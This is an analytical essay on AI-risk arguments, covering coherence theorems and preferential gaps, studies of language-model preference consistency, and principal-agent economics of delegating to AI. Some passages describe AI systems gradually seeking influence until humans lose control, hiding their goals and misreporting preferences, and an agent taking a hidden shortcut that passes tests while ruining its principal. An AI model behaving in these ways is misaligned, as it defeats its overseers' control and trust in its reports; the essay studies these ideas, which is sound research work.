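Completeness needs an argument, though it can seem trivial because an agent always has to choose something. There are two ways to have no strict preference between two things, *indifference* and a *preferential gap*, and completeness rules out the second. Someone who is indifferent between two $10 piles will prefer one as soon as it has $11. Someone with a preferential gap between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may still be torn if a dollar comes with the egg.

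There is a money pump aimed at gaps. Let A be the egg, A− the egg minus a dollar, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A−, but has a gap between A and B and another between A− and B. It starts with A and knows which offers are coming:

```
Node 1: keep A  ───────────────>  ends with A
   └── swap A for B
         Node 2: keep B  ──────>  ends with B
            └── swap B for A−  ─>  ends with A−
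```

The agent's preferences allow it to swap at node 1 and again at node 2. If it does both, it ends up with A− when it could have kept A. This can't happen to an agent with complete preferences. If such an agent were indifferent between A and B, it would prefer B to A− and refuse the second swap.

However, nothing forces the agent with gaps to make both swaps. Thornley proposes a rule that the agent never choose an option worse than one it previously turned down. At node 2, the agent has already turned down A, and A− is worse than A, so the agent keeps B. This goes against none of its preferences because it didn't prefer A− to B.

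Thornley proves that the rule never requires the agent to act against a strict preference, if its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers and its own later choices. Suppose the agent turned down A and must now choose between B and C. At least one of them isn't worse than A, because otherwise the agent would have stayed with A. The rule could require the agent to act against a strict preference only if it ruled out B for being worse than A, and C was worse than B. But then, by transitivity, C would also be worse than A, which contradicts the fact that at least one of the two isn't.

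The rule as stated doesn't cover every case, because it takes into account only what has already happened. Suppose the offer at node 2 were A+, the egg plus a dollar. An agent that kept A at node 1 would miss A+, and the rule wouldn't have stopped it. The agent can avoid this by planning. Before the first offer, it rules out every final outcome that is worse than another it could reach, picks one of the rest, and sticks to it. No later offer can be strictly better than its pick, because the agent compared all the reachable outcomes at the start. So when the offers are known and no chance is involved, an agent with gaps can avoid dominated strategies entirely, and premise 1 is false.

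An agent might turn down X for a gamble that looks better, and then lose the gamble. Thornley's original rule would then forbid the agent from accepting a slightly worse version of X, even if that was better than what it had left. When a commenter pointed this out, Thornley restricted the rule to cases where no uncertainty has been resolved since the agent turned down X.

The assumption that the agent knows the offers in advance is harder to defend for a real AI. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but has a gap between A and C. Offered A or C, it might take C, then pay a penny to swap C for B and another to swap B for A. It ends up with A but is two cents poorer than if it had taken A at the start, as it would have done with foresight. Thornley conceded that this pump seems to work on agents without foresight, which may be a reason to expect advanced AI to have transitive preferences.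 But agents with complete preferences can also end up with a dominated outcome when offers surprise them, so surprise alone isn't an argument for completeness.

The case for independence has similar problems. Yudkowsky's money pump uses a switch that determines which of Allais's lotteries a person will play. The person pays a penny to flip the switch before a coin toss, and another to flip it back afterward. Someone who looks ahead will see that they would flip it back, so they won't pay to flip it in the first place. Gustafsson's pumps are more careful, but Thornley notes that the ones for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness. Gustafsson himself claims only "almost" a money-pump argument for continuity. *On The Independence Axiom* (2026) argues that agents can drop independence without becoming irrational or exploitable.

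### Replies to Thornley

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected that Thornley was quibbling over words. He argued that the cited results are real theorems about a kind of coherence, and that every theorem has assumptions. Nobody, he said, would write a post called "There are no voting impossibility theorems" just because those theorems don't cover every voting system. Shah, another safety researcher, agreed with Thornley about the mathematics but thought plain-English summaries of theorems always leave out some conditions.

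The objection to the title has some merit, but it leaves out that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences. Those two conditions are half of what the coherence argument is supposed to establish, so premise 1 is false even if the theorem is called a coherence theorem.

Yudkowsky tried to supply the missing theorem in the comments. He would get transitivity by charging the agent a penny for each step around a cycle of preferences. He would get completeness by swapping any two goods the agent can't compare in whichever direction helps the money pump, since an agent with no preference shouldn't object. The rest of the proof would come from the complete class theorem. Thornley answered that the penny argument only rules out cycles, which is weaker than transitivity, and that an agent following the rule *would* object to some swaps.

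Yudkowsky then asked for a concrete example of a powerful agent that doesn't fit expected utility and isn't dominated. One commenter suggested an agent that remembers what it has turned down and prefers one basket of apples and bananas to another only if the first has at least as many of each fruit and more of one. This agent can get more of everything it wants without setting an exchange rate between apples and bananas. Although this is a toy example, it is enough to refute a claim about all agents.

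Gustafsson's book gives a stronger reply, a pump that forces an agent with gaps to lose. By Decision-Tree Separability, swapping B for A− at node 2 can't be irrational, since A is no longer available and the agent doesn't prefer B to A−. But making both swaps is irrational, because the agent ends up with A− when it could have kept A. So the mistake must be at node 1, and a rational agent must keep A whenever the alternative is a later choice between A− and B. Gustafsson builds the pump from this requirement.

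Gustafsson's argument works if one accepts separability. But it is about what rationality requires, and the coherence argument depends on a prediction about what AI systems will do. Getting from one to the other requires the transfer assumption. An AI that remembers its refusals violates separability and loses nothing by it, so the threat of loss gives it no reason to change. Gustafsson argues that sticking to plans in this way is irrational, but even if he's right, it doesn't follow that training would remove the habit.

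A weaker result still seems to hold. Another commenter conjectured that an agent with transitive but incomplete preferences acts as if it picked a utility function at random and then maximized it. Thornley thought this sounded right and said it roughly matched an existing theorem. He also accepted that the rule fills gaps in the agent's preferences over time, because each option the agent refuses limits what it can choose later. After enough varied choices, it must act as if its preferences were complete, though that might take a very long time or never happen.

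### Any behavior maximizes some utility function

Rohin Shah had attacked a different part of the argument in 2018. He argued that even if an advanced AI does maximize expected utility, we can infer nothing from that about how it will behave. For example, a robot that lies on the floor and twitches is a perfect utility maximizer if its utility function assigns 1 to the exact history of twitches it produces and 0 to every other history. Ronny Fernandez's *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reduces the objection to two premises: any behavior maximizes some utility function, and not all behavior is goal-directed. Fernandez considers the objection technically sound but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and goals.

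Shah added that the theorem is mostly about how to handle probabilities. If an AI could predict everything, the theorem would require only that it rank outcomes consistently. Fears about AI would presumably still apply in that case, so they must come from something other than the theorem.

Shah's claim that every agent fits expected utility is compatible with Thornley's description of agents that don't, because the two concern preferences about different things. Consider an agent that pays to swap vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. It is wasting money if it cares about flavors, but it may be getting exactly what it wants if it cares about whole sequences of trades. So the claim that every capable agent maximizes expected utility is false if utility is about flavors, and if utility is about entire histories, the claim is true but predicts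 nothing. Gustafsson avoids the second problem by counting two outcomes as different only when it is rational to prefer one of them, but that is another rule about rationality, and an AI may not follow it.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replied that Shah had shown only what is logically possible, and that coherence can make some behavior more likely without ruling anything out. Grace also argued that an observer can always invent a utility function under which an agent's behavior is coherent, but the agent's actual internal preferences may still conflict.

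Grace's example is an assistant that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then takes a $1 discount for going only in the evening. It now pays $6 a week, $1 more than at the start, and can't use the classes. If it wants its owner to have both money and a good membership, it has a reason to fix its preferences. Its makers would have a similar reason, and rival assistants that waste less would have an advantage. Grace expects the repaired version to want roughly the same things as before and to pursue them more effectively.

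No one knows how strong this pressure is. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), also by Grace, says that the pressure can act on an agent from within only if the agent detects the inconsistency, stands to lose enough to bother, wants to avoid the loss, and can change its own preferences. It concludes that, for all anyone knows, the pressure is often too weak to matter. Humans have been under this pressure for hundreds of thousands of years and still choose inconsistently.

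Grace wrote before Thornley, and his objection narrows her conclusion. If an agent loses nothing by keeping its preferential gaps, no waste pushes it to close them. The pressure she describes would remove cycles and conflicting exchange rates but leave many gaps. It also acts only on existing preferences, so it can sharpen an AI's goals but can't explain why the AI has them.

### Maximizers that don't seek control

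Some recent critics accept that useful AI systems will maximize utility but deny that this would lead them to try to control the world. A utility function can score *actions* as well as their results. For example, one trading program might maximize only profit, while a second scores 1 for copying each legal trade the first would make, and 1 for making no trade whenever the first would break the law. The second program fits expected-utility theory and still obeys the law. Chess programs already have this kind of limit. They play far better than any human but consider only legal moves, so they never try to win by hacking the opponent's computer.

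These examples refute the claim that maximizing utility *implies* seeking power, but they don't show that companies will build such systems. It is usually easier to tell whether a trade made money than whether it was proper. A company could train an unconstrained trader and then train a second system to copy only its acceptable actions, which might cost about twice as much. But if the first system were dangerous enough, it could do harm before the second was trained. Competition may also favor systems with fewer limits.

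Proponents reply to Shah and these critics that training rewards results, so it should weed out an AI that values a peculiar history of twitches or goes around in circles. This is a reasonable argument for expecting AI systems to care about outcomes, and Shah came to think that powerful AI would probably be goal-directed. But the argument is about training and doesn't need von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

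### How closely did proponents check?

The theorem is not in doubt, and Gustafsson's money pump is a good reason to expect capable agents to avoid circular preferences. But the claim that any agent that avoids pointless losses must maximize expected utility fails, and so does the claim that a maximizer must be dangerous. Thornley does not conclude that AI is safe. He says that future systems may be maximizers for other reasons, and that systems that aren't could still be dangerous.

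Proponents checked this borrowed result poorly. As Thornley says, anyone could have found the error by reading the theorems, yet it lasted about fifteen years in papers and posts that he lists. Not all decision theorists had taken completeness for granted. Robert Aumann, later a Nobel laureate in economics, published a theory of utility without it in 1962. Yudkowsky's essay borrows selectively from the field, whether or not he intended it to. It mentions only "a scattering of academic competitors" to expected utility, and explains them by remarking that "academia is academia."

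Asymmetric scrutiny is harder to show. The closest thing to an unwelcome result of similar quality is Thornley's own post. Habryka first responded that it seemed wrong and that he expected someone to write up the details. More than a year later, a reader looked for those details and couldn't find them. Yudkowsky had accepted premise 1 because of a theorem he couldn't explain simply, but he dismissed Thornley's argument against it in a few lines. Strong prior beliefs are a weaker excuse here than they would be for dismissing an experiment, because anyone can check a short proof.

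On the other hand, most of the correction came from inside AI safety. Shah and Grace both work on AI risk, and Thornley wrote his post during a fellowship at the Center for AI Safety. Proponents also have some reason to welcome his result. He has since proposed training AI systems to have preferential gaps so that they will let people shut them down. He thinks safety researchers had overlooked this idea because they believed the coherence argument.

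## Evidence that people and AI models choose inconsistently

Only experiments can show whether real decision-makers obey the axioms of expected utility. Economists and psychologists have tested people since the 1950s, and in 2025 and 2026 several research teams asked language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, similar questions. Both proponents who expect AI to become a consistent maximizer and skeptics who doubt it can find support in the results.

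### Human choices

In 1953 Maurice Allais published the puzzle that Yudkowsky's essay simplifies. In its usual dollar form, people make two choices:

- *First choice:* A gives $1 million for certain. B gives a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing.
- *Second choice:* C gives an 11% chance of $1 million and otherwise nothing. D gives a 10% chance of $5 million and otherwise nothing.

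Many people pick A and D, and as in Yudkowsky's version, no utility function fits both choices. With the utility of nothing again set at 0, picking A means that 0.11 × u($1M) > 0.10 × u($5M), after subtracting 0.89 × u($1M) from both sides. Picking D means that 0.11 × u($1M) < 0.10 × u($5M).

A and B share an 89% chance of $1 million, C and D share an 89% chance of nothing, and the two choices are otherwise the same. Independence requires people to ignore the shared part, so anyone who picks A should pick C. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found a similar pattern with smaller sums in 1979. Of 95 people, 80% preferred 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain to an 80% chance of 4,000. When the probabilities were cut to 25% and 20%, 65% preferred the gamble on 4,000.

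People who pick A and D aren't necessarily confused. They might feel that getting nothing after turning down a sure million is worse than getting nothing in the second choice, where that was likely anyway. If these count as two different outcomes, the contradiction disappears, but a theory that lets outcomes be distinguished this way rules out far fewer patterns of choice.

Another anomaly, the *preference reversal*, threatened a more basic assumption than independence. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic had found that people contradict themselves when they choose between two bets and then put a price on each. In a typical pair, the safe bet has a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and a 1/36 chance of losing $1. The risky bet has an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and a 25/36 chance of losing $1.50. Both are worth about $3.85 on average. Many people choose the safe bet but demand more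 money to give up the risky one.

Suppose someone chooses the safe bet over the risky one, but prices the safe bet at $3.50 and the risky bet at $5. These prices mean that they like each bet as much as that amount of money. Since they like $5 more than $3.50, by transitivity they should prefer the risky bet, but they chose the safe one.

Grether and Plott (1979), two Caltech economists who didn't believe the psychologists' finding, report experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics" in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*. They listed thirteen possible explanations and controlled for as many as they could. Among these were that subjects had no real money at stake, that they misunderstood the task, and that the experimenters were psychologists, whom subjects might suspect of tricking them. Subjects still reversed their preferences.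 When they chose the safe bet, they priced the risky one higher 56% of the time with nothing at stake and 70% of the time when playing for real money. Economists have since questioned whether money made the effect stronger, because the usual way of counting reversals can mislead.

Grether and Plott probably wouldn't have run so many checks on a result they liked, so this looks like asymmetric scrutiny. But it did no harm, because they chose tests that could go against them and published the unfavorable results. The scrutiny also made the finding more credible, since economists could no longer blame it on careless work by psychologists.

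Skeptics of the coherence argument can quote the warning in Grether and Plott's abstract that, taken at face value, the data suggest "no optimization principles of any sort" behind even the simplest choices. Quoting only that would be selective, because Grether went on to study how markets and incentives affect the reversals in Cox and Grether (1996), *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*. In some experiments where people repeated the task and got feedback, their reversals stopped leaning in one direction and looked more like ordinary mistakes.

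The economist John List found something similar for the *endowment effect*, people's tendency to value a thing more once they own it. At a sports memorabilia show, List gave each person one of two collectibles of similar value, chosen at random, and offered to swap it for the other. About half the people should have received the one they liked less and traded it. Fewer than a quarter of ordinary collectors traded, compared with nearly half of professional dealers. List also tested whether the difference arose because people who part with things easily are more likely to become dealers, and concluded in 2003 that experience itself mattered.

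Proponents can read this as evidence that people learn from losses to choose consistently, and add that an AI gets far more practice in training than any dealer gets in a lifetime. Skeptics can reply that adults with decades of everyday buying and selling still showed the effect, so people seem to become consistent only in what they do constantly. Both readings depend on an assumption about whether training an AI resembles trading with one's own money, which List didn't test. It is also unclear what the collectors got wrong, since someone with a preferential gap between the two items could keep whichever one they were given and lose nothing by it.

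### Four studies of AI models

Four recent studies tested language models for coherence. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, reported that models' preferences become more coherent as models get larger. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, wrote gradually better or worse versions of statements from that study and found much less coherence. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested whether models' moral judgments fit any ranking. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured whether a model that gets something wrong does so the same way every time.

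| Study | Models | Task | Measure | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | 18 open and 5 proprietary, including GPT-4o | Choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes | How often three preferences form a cycle | Under 1% in the largest models |
| Ajayi and colleagues | 16 configurations, including GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 | Compare seven graded versions of 100 statements with 30 fixed ones | How often a better version never does worse | 59.5% on average, ranging from 10.1% to 80.1% |
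| Wasson and colleagues | 5, including GPT-5.2, with reasoning turned off | Pick the worse of two moral violations | Whether 21 choices fit one ranking | 36 of 60 sets did |
| Hägele and colleagues | Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family | Answer test questions and fix software, many times each | Share of error that comes from inconsistency | Rises with longer reasoning, mixed results for size |

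**Utilities from forced choices.** Mazeika and colleagues asked models which of two states of the world they preferred, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. The models could answer only "A" or "B." The researchers asked repeatedly, in both orders, and then fitted a model in which the utility of each outcome x varies around an average μₓ with a standard deviation σₓ. The probability of choosing x over y is then

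P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by one combined standard deviation, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

The researchers avoided the problem with the twitching robot, whose utility function fits whatever it does, by setting the list of outcomes in advance and checking whether the fitted utilities predicted choices that weren't used to fit them. The predictions were better for larger models, which also valued gambles at closer to the average utility of their possible results. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

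The evidence on completeness is weaker. Mazeika and colleagues treat decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but a format with only two answers can't distinguish indifference from a preferential gap. When offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o picked whichever came first. It always took the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when the sum was $1,000. The researchers conclude that it was indifferent at $3,000. But an indifferent chooser should take the money if the offer rises by even a dollar, and the sums tested were thousands of dollars apart, so they can't show whether GPT-4o would.

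**Graded variations.** Ajayi and colleagues reasoned that a model which prefers one statement to another should still prefer it after that statement is improved. They used one AI model to write "ladders" of seven versions, from worst to best, with the original in the middle, and a second model to check the order. They counted how often the model being tested chose each version over each of 30 fixed statements. A ladder passes against a statement only if its win rate never falls from one version to the next. A ladder whose seven versions were chosen 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 48%, 75% and 90% of the time would fail because of the dip from 50% to 48%.

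The test is very strict, so an average pass rate of 59.5% is less bad than it sounds. If each of the six steps up a ladder had an independent 92% chance of avoiding a dip, about 60% of ladders would pass. A win rate that never changes also passes. This may have helped Opus 4.6 with reasoning, which had the highest score (80.1%) but showed a statistically reliable upward trend in only 58% of cases, the lowest share of any configuration. Still, the models did contradict themselves. When they directly compared two versions from the same ladder, they picked the better one 97% of the time on average, so they could usually tell which was better but failed to apply that judgment consistently.

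The study is also evidence against the claim that larger models are more coherent. Without reasoning, the pass rate was 25% for the smallest GPT-5.4 model, 54% for the middle one and 41% for the largest. Reasoning raised the rates to 58%, 74% and 59%. Three models from one family are too few to settle whether the claim is true, particularly since companies often train small models to imitate large ones. Ajayi and colleagues also suggest that models are least coherent about contested subjects such as religion because they absorb the contradictions in what people write. That is plausible, but only one of the 100 ladders was about religion.

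**Moral rankings.** Wasson and colleagues used seven moral principles, including fairness, loyalty and physical care, which can be paired in 21 ways. Models judged which of two violations was worse, at six levels of severity and in both orders of presentation. With five models, that made 60 sets of choices. The study used three tests of whether a set is orderly:

- *A single ranking, loosely followed.* For every pair, the model gives at least a 50% probability to the violation that the ranking puts higher. Of the 60 sets, 36 passed.
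- *A single ranking, firmly followed.* The threshold is 90%, and 8 sets passed.
- *A mixture of rankings.* The model may switch between rankings, as long as each is transitive. Here 13 sets passed.

Wasson and colleagues emphasize how weak and unstable the order is, but one could also stress how much order there is. Only 5,040 of the 2²¹ ways to settle 21 pairs fit a ranking, so a model that flipped coins would pass the loosest test about once in 400 tries. A 40% failure rate is also closer to the figure in *Utility Engineering* than it looks. Seven principles contain 35 groups of three, and if 1% of those groups formed cycles independently, about 30% of sets of seven would contain at least one cycle.

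The more damaging result concerns presentation order. Swapping which violation came first changed the ranking, or the way in which the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's choices over both orders and all severity levels. Four of the five models now had a clean ranking, even though for several of them it matched none of the rankings in the separate sets. An invented example with three options shows how averaging can do this:

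| | X beats Y | Y beats Z | X beats Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| One order | 90% | 90% | 40% |
| Reverse order | 40% | 40% | 90% |
| Average | 65% | 65% | 65% |

Each order on its own produces a cycle, but the average ranks X above Y above Z.

*Utility Engineering* also averages over presentation order. Mazeika and colleagues defend this by arguing that models express indifference by picking the same letter in both orders, and they show that averaging makes the utilities predict choices better. But averaging would also improve predictions if models picked the same letter because of a position bias unrelated to indifference. Wasson and colleagues averaged over severity as well as order, so their result is a warning about *Utility Engineering*'s method but doesn't prove that its findings are artifacts.

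Wasson and colleagues cite research finding that human choices, including moral ones, satisfy suitable tests of transitivity. So a skeptic who says that AI is inconsistent "just like people" may be overstating how inconsistent people are, since their reputation for inconsistency comes largely from anomalies. The models also had to answer without reasoning first, and Ajayi's results suggest that this worsened their performance.

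**Consistent and inconsistent errors.** Hägele and colleagues weren't measuring preferences. They gave models tasks with known right answers, usually at least 30 times each, and divided the error into two parts. *Bias* is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and *variance* is how much its answers scatter around that average:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Error-incoherence = Variance / Error

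Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance. A value of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 means its mistakes have no consistent direction. Because it is a share, a model can reduce both its bias and its variance and still score worse. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, and a large one has 0.02 and 0.03. The large model has an eighth of the small one's total error, but its error-incoherence is 60%, compared with 25% for the small one.

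The most robust finding is that errors become less consistent as models reason for longer or take more actions. Hard questions take longer, so Hägele and colleagues also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were less consistent. Even this might reflect the questions rather than the models, because short reasoning may lead to only one or two of the possible answers, while long reasoning could lead to any of them. The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions but less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy.

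Hägele and colleagues conclude from this that future AI failures may resemble industrial accidents more often than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

These measures have little in common, as an imaginary model that always answers "A" shows. *Utility Engineering* averages over both orders of the options, so the model would look indifferent to everything, which counts as a lack of coherence. In *Incoherent Values?* the win rate would be exactly half at every step of every ladder, which earns a perfect score. In *The Hot Mess of AI* the model's errors would be perfectly consistent. Conversely, a poker program that bluffs at random because that is the best strategy has a sensible goal, but it could look incoherent to a researcher who expects the same play each time.

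The coherence argument uses the word in yet another sense, to mean that an agent doesn't throw away things it values over a series of decisions. None of the four studies tested this, since none offered a model a series of trades. A proponent who cites *Utility Engineering* as proof that AI avoids dominated strategies is applying its findings to something it didn't test, and so is a skeptic who cites *The Hot Mess of AI* as proof that AI doesn't avoid them.

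### How LessWrong received two of the studies

Many AI-risk proponents write on LessWrong. They should welcome *Utility Engineering*, which suggests that AI systems acquire goals of their own as they get larger, more than *The Hot Mess of AI*, which suggests that the systems won't pursue such goals steadily. Both papers draw bold conclusions from a narrow measurement, so LessWrong discussions of them are a good place to look for a double standard.

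Commenters did criticize *Utility Engineering*. One objected that the paper had shown only that models answer simple questions consistently, and had called this utility maximization. A defender pointed to the free-response test. Critics answered that a model's choice of which painting it would save is still a *stated* preference, and that the claim requires evidence from actions with real consequences, but neither side changed its position. Another commenter liked the research but found the title grandiose, since nearly all of the paper is about measuring utilities rather than engineering them.

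In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), a full-length rebuttal of *The Hot Mess of AI*, a user called RobertM argued that the paper relies on the everyday meaning of "incoherent," emphasizes the minority of results in which larger models did worse, and draws conclusions about superintelligent AI that no such experiment could support. RobertM pointed out that, by the paper's measure, a system with almost no error could count as highly incoherent, and a rock would be perfectly coherent.

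The main complaint, that a narrow measurement had been given a grand name, is the same in both cases, so the welcome paper didn't escape it. Other objections carry over to different degrees:

- *Extrapolation.* RobertM objected to predicting how superintelligent AI will fail from tests of much weaker models. This applies about equally to *Utility Engineering*, which infers from 2024 models that AI increasingly uses its utilities to guide decisions as it scales.
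- *Deception.* RobertM also complained that the paper ignores AI systems that hide their goals. A system like that could just as easily give false answers about its preferences.
- *Stated preferences.* This objection to *Utility Engineering* is weaker against *The Hot Mess of AI*, because some of its tests had models repair real software.
- *Selective reporting.* RobertM's complaint about model size applies less to *Utility Engineering*, which found more uniform trends. *Incoherent Values?* did later dispute them.
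- *Motive.* Some commenters suspected the *Hot Mess* authors, most of whom have ties to Anthropic, of trying to reassure the public. One could as easily suspect the Center for AI Safety, which warns of extinction risk and led *Utility Engineering*, of wanting to alarm it.

The tone was harsher toward the unwelcome paper. RobertM called one passage of the accompanying blog post "slop", though he apologized in advance for the snark, and a commenter called the paper's premise ridiculous. Another commenter hadn't even skimmed the paper but expected its authors to be bad at philosophy, and also said that LessWrong users were probably confused about coherence too. The main critic of *Utility Engineering* also admitted not having read that paper carefully.

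David Johnston defended the *Hot Mess* paper. He argued that if AI becomes highly capable before it acquires the right goals, its failures should be consistent, because it would competently pursue the same wrong goal each time. Inconsistent failures are therefore at least weak evidence against that scenario. Johnston also pointed out that RobertM had misreported some of the results, and RobertM corrected the post.

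A reply on behalf of the *Hot Mess* authors agreed that the word "coherence" had confused people and that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment, especially for superintelligence. The authors then revised both texts. The paper now says "error-incoherence," and the blog post by Hägele and colleagues calls the results "a piece of evidence" about future failures instead of "evidence." It also has a new item on the method's limits. But the paper still predicts that AI is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently, and it still argues that systems which optimize a fixed goal are vanishingly rare among all possible systems. RobertM had attacked that argument, responding in text he had an AI model write that the same is true of systems that produce grammatical English.

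Two threads cannot establish a rate of bias, either on LessWrong or among proponents in general, and these two are not closely matched. The *Hot Mess* blog post overclaimed, as its authors admitted, which may explain much of the harsher treatment. A post written as a rebuttal will also attract people who already agree with it. Readers who had good reason to expect capable AI to be consistent would also be right to find the *Hot Mess* conclusion less believable from the start. Raising the objections about extrapolation and deception only against the unwelcome paper would be harder to excuse, because those objections concern what such experiments can show, whatever the result.

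## The economics of delegation and trade

Proponents brought expected-utility theorems into the AI-risk debate, and skeptics have brought in two theories from economics. *Principal-agent theory* deals with what people lose when they delegate work to someone whose interests differ from theirs. Skeptics have used it to argue that delegating to AI is unlikely to end in disaster. The theory of *comparative advantage* explains why two parties can both gain from trade even when one is better at everything. People use it to argue that humans will still have a place alongside much more capable machines. Proponents dispute both arguments, but they also rely on economic models, which their objections might undermine too.

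### A contract with hidden effort

In the basic model, a *principal* hires an *agent* to do a job. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) explains that the principal gets the reward while the agent bears the cost. The principal can't see what the agent does, so the agent is tempted to cut corners and the principal can pay only for results. Economists call this problem *moral hazard*.

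Suppose a client hires a programmer to write software that is worth $1,000 if it works and nothing if it doesn't. Careful work costs the programmer $30 in time and trouble, and succeeds 90% of the time. Careless work costs nothing and succeeds 60% of the time. The client can't watch the programmer, but can run tests that reveal whether the software works, and offers a bonus *b* if it passes. The programmer will be careful only if

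0.9*b* − 30 ≥ 0.6*b*,

so the bonus must be at least $100. The programmer then expects to earn 0.9 × $100 = $90 for work that cost $30. The extra $60 is an *agency rent*, which the agent earns because the principal can't see everything. The client expects a profit of $900 − $90 = $810, which still beats the $600 that careless work would bring with no bonus.

Hidden effort produces a rent here only because the client can't pay less than zero, a standard assumption that *Dynamics and Contracts for an Agent with Misspecified Beliefs* (2024) also makes. If the client could pay $40 for success and charge $60 for failure, careful work would earn 0.9 × $40 − 0.1 × $60 = $30 on average. This equals the cost of the work, so the rent would disappear.

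### Hanson's challenge to Christiano

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a catastrophe that begins gradually, as AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, such as profits or a low number of complaints, and these goals diverge from what people want. Some systems also seek influence, and humans eventually lose control. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Robin Hanson replied that this scenario describes agents failing their principals, a problem economists have studied at length.

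Hanson thought that rents and losses probably grow in proportion to the work people delegate. If every dollar figure in the programmer's contract doubled, the rent would double to $120, but so would the client's profit. As Hanson read it, Christiano's scenario requires losses to grow so much faster than gains that people end up worse off than before. He knew of nothing in the literature to support that. He pointed out that economists usually model agents as perfectly rational and still get modest rents, and that they haven't found smarter agents to be more of a problem. He suspected that a twelve-year-old monarch would do better with more capable advisers. He concluded that the burden of argument lies with those who think AI is radically different.

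Whether a smarter agent is worse depends on what "smarter" means. In the programmer's contract, the bonus is the cost of careful work divided by how much care raises the chance of passing the tests. The rent is the bonus times the chance that careless work passes.

| Version of the contract | Bonus | Programmer's rent | Client's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $100 | $60 | $810 |
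| Careful work costs the programmer only $15 | $50 | $30 | $855 |
| Careless work still succeeds 60% of the time but passes the tests 80% of the time | $300 | $240 | $630 |

A programmer costs less to employ if they find the work easier, but more if they are better at making bad work look good. Hanson's list of things that make delegation harder includes hidden information and easy coordination among agents, and a proponent could argue that many copies of one AI model would be worse on both counts. Hanson replied in the comments that only some kinds of information cause trouble, mainly information about an agent's ability and effort, and that he saw no obvious reason why smarter agents would have much more of it. That may be true, but it is his own judgment about AI and doesn't come from the literature.

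The client makes at least $600 in every version, because the client can always offer no bonus and accept careless work. The worst thing the programmer can do in this model is be careless. As one commenter told Hanson, a standard model with a rational principal can't represent an agent that leaves the principal worse off than not delegating.

### Enforcement, unawareness and brittle models

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, objected that Hanson had looked only at settings where courts and other institutions punish serious betrayal, which they often fail to do in politics. Edward V of England, for example, was a boy when his "protector," Richard III, deposed him and probably had him killed. Armstrong argued that Hanson's conclusion depends on institutions or rivals being able to restrain powerful AI, which is a separate question. The royal examples don't by themselves show that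 a gap in ability makes betrayal more likely, since advisers have deposed plenty of adult rulers too. Armstrong would need to show that child rulers were betrayed more often. Hanson also said that much of the literature doesn't assume enforceable contracts.

Carlier and Davidson (2020) consulted several economists and examined the dispute in more detail in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* They agreed that most of the models assume enforceable contracts but didn't think this was the main problem with Hanson's argument. They argued that if people couldn't enforce contracts with AI, people would soon notice and stop using it. A commenter pointed out that this assumes the problem becomes apparent while people can still stop.

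They also asked Christiano whether his scenario requires enormous rents. He said it doesn't, because he expects ordinary rents to make AI systems collectively rich. Humans would probably be richer too, but they would have a smaller share of influence over the future and could end up worse off in absolute terms if a conflict followed. He compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans better off unless the two countries come into conflict. Carlier and Davidson thought Hanson's reading of the original essay had been reasonable. Christiano's clarification answers Hanson, but it moves the catastrophe to after the agents have been paid, and principal-agent theory doesn't cover what they do with the money.

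The standard models are harder to reconcile with an older scenario, associated with Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an AI achieves its goal by a disastrous route that its designers never thought of. The economist Daniel Garrett told Carlier and Davidson that this scenario is easy to model, and that economists may neglect it because the conclusion follows so directly. The example of the programmer's contract needs only one change, which is to add a shortcut that costs the programmer nothing and always passes the tests, but later costs the client $100,000. A client who doesn't know about the shortcut will offer the usual $100 bonus. The programmer can earn $60 by working carefully or $100 by taking the shortcut, and so takes the shortcut.

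The programmer gains only $40 from ruining the client, so an agent's modest rents don't rule out enormous losses for the client. Carlier and Davidson overlook this when they use rents to measure the cost of an AI accident.

They also complain more generally that principal-agent models are brittle, meaning small changes in assumptions can change the results. According to a textbook they quote, there are "very few general results" about the best form of contract. They found only two papers in which the principal is less rational than the agent, though they don't describe how they searched. They conclude that the existing literature offers little evidence for or against either scenario.

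Hanson replied that he had never called the literature strong evidence against Christiano and had only argued about who bears the burden of proof. He added that people constantly dismiss economics because its conclusions depend on unproven assumptions, though they could make the same objection to any theory in any field.

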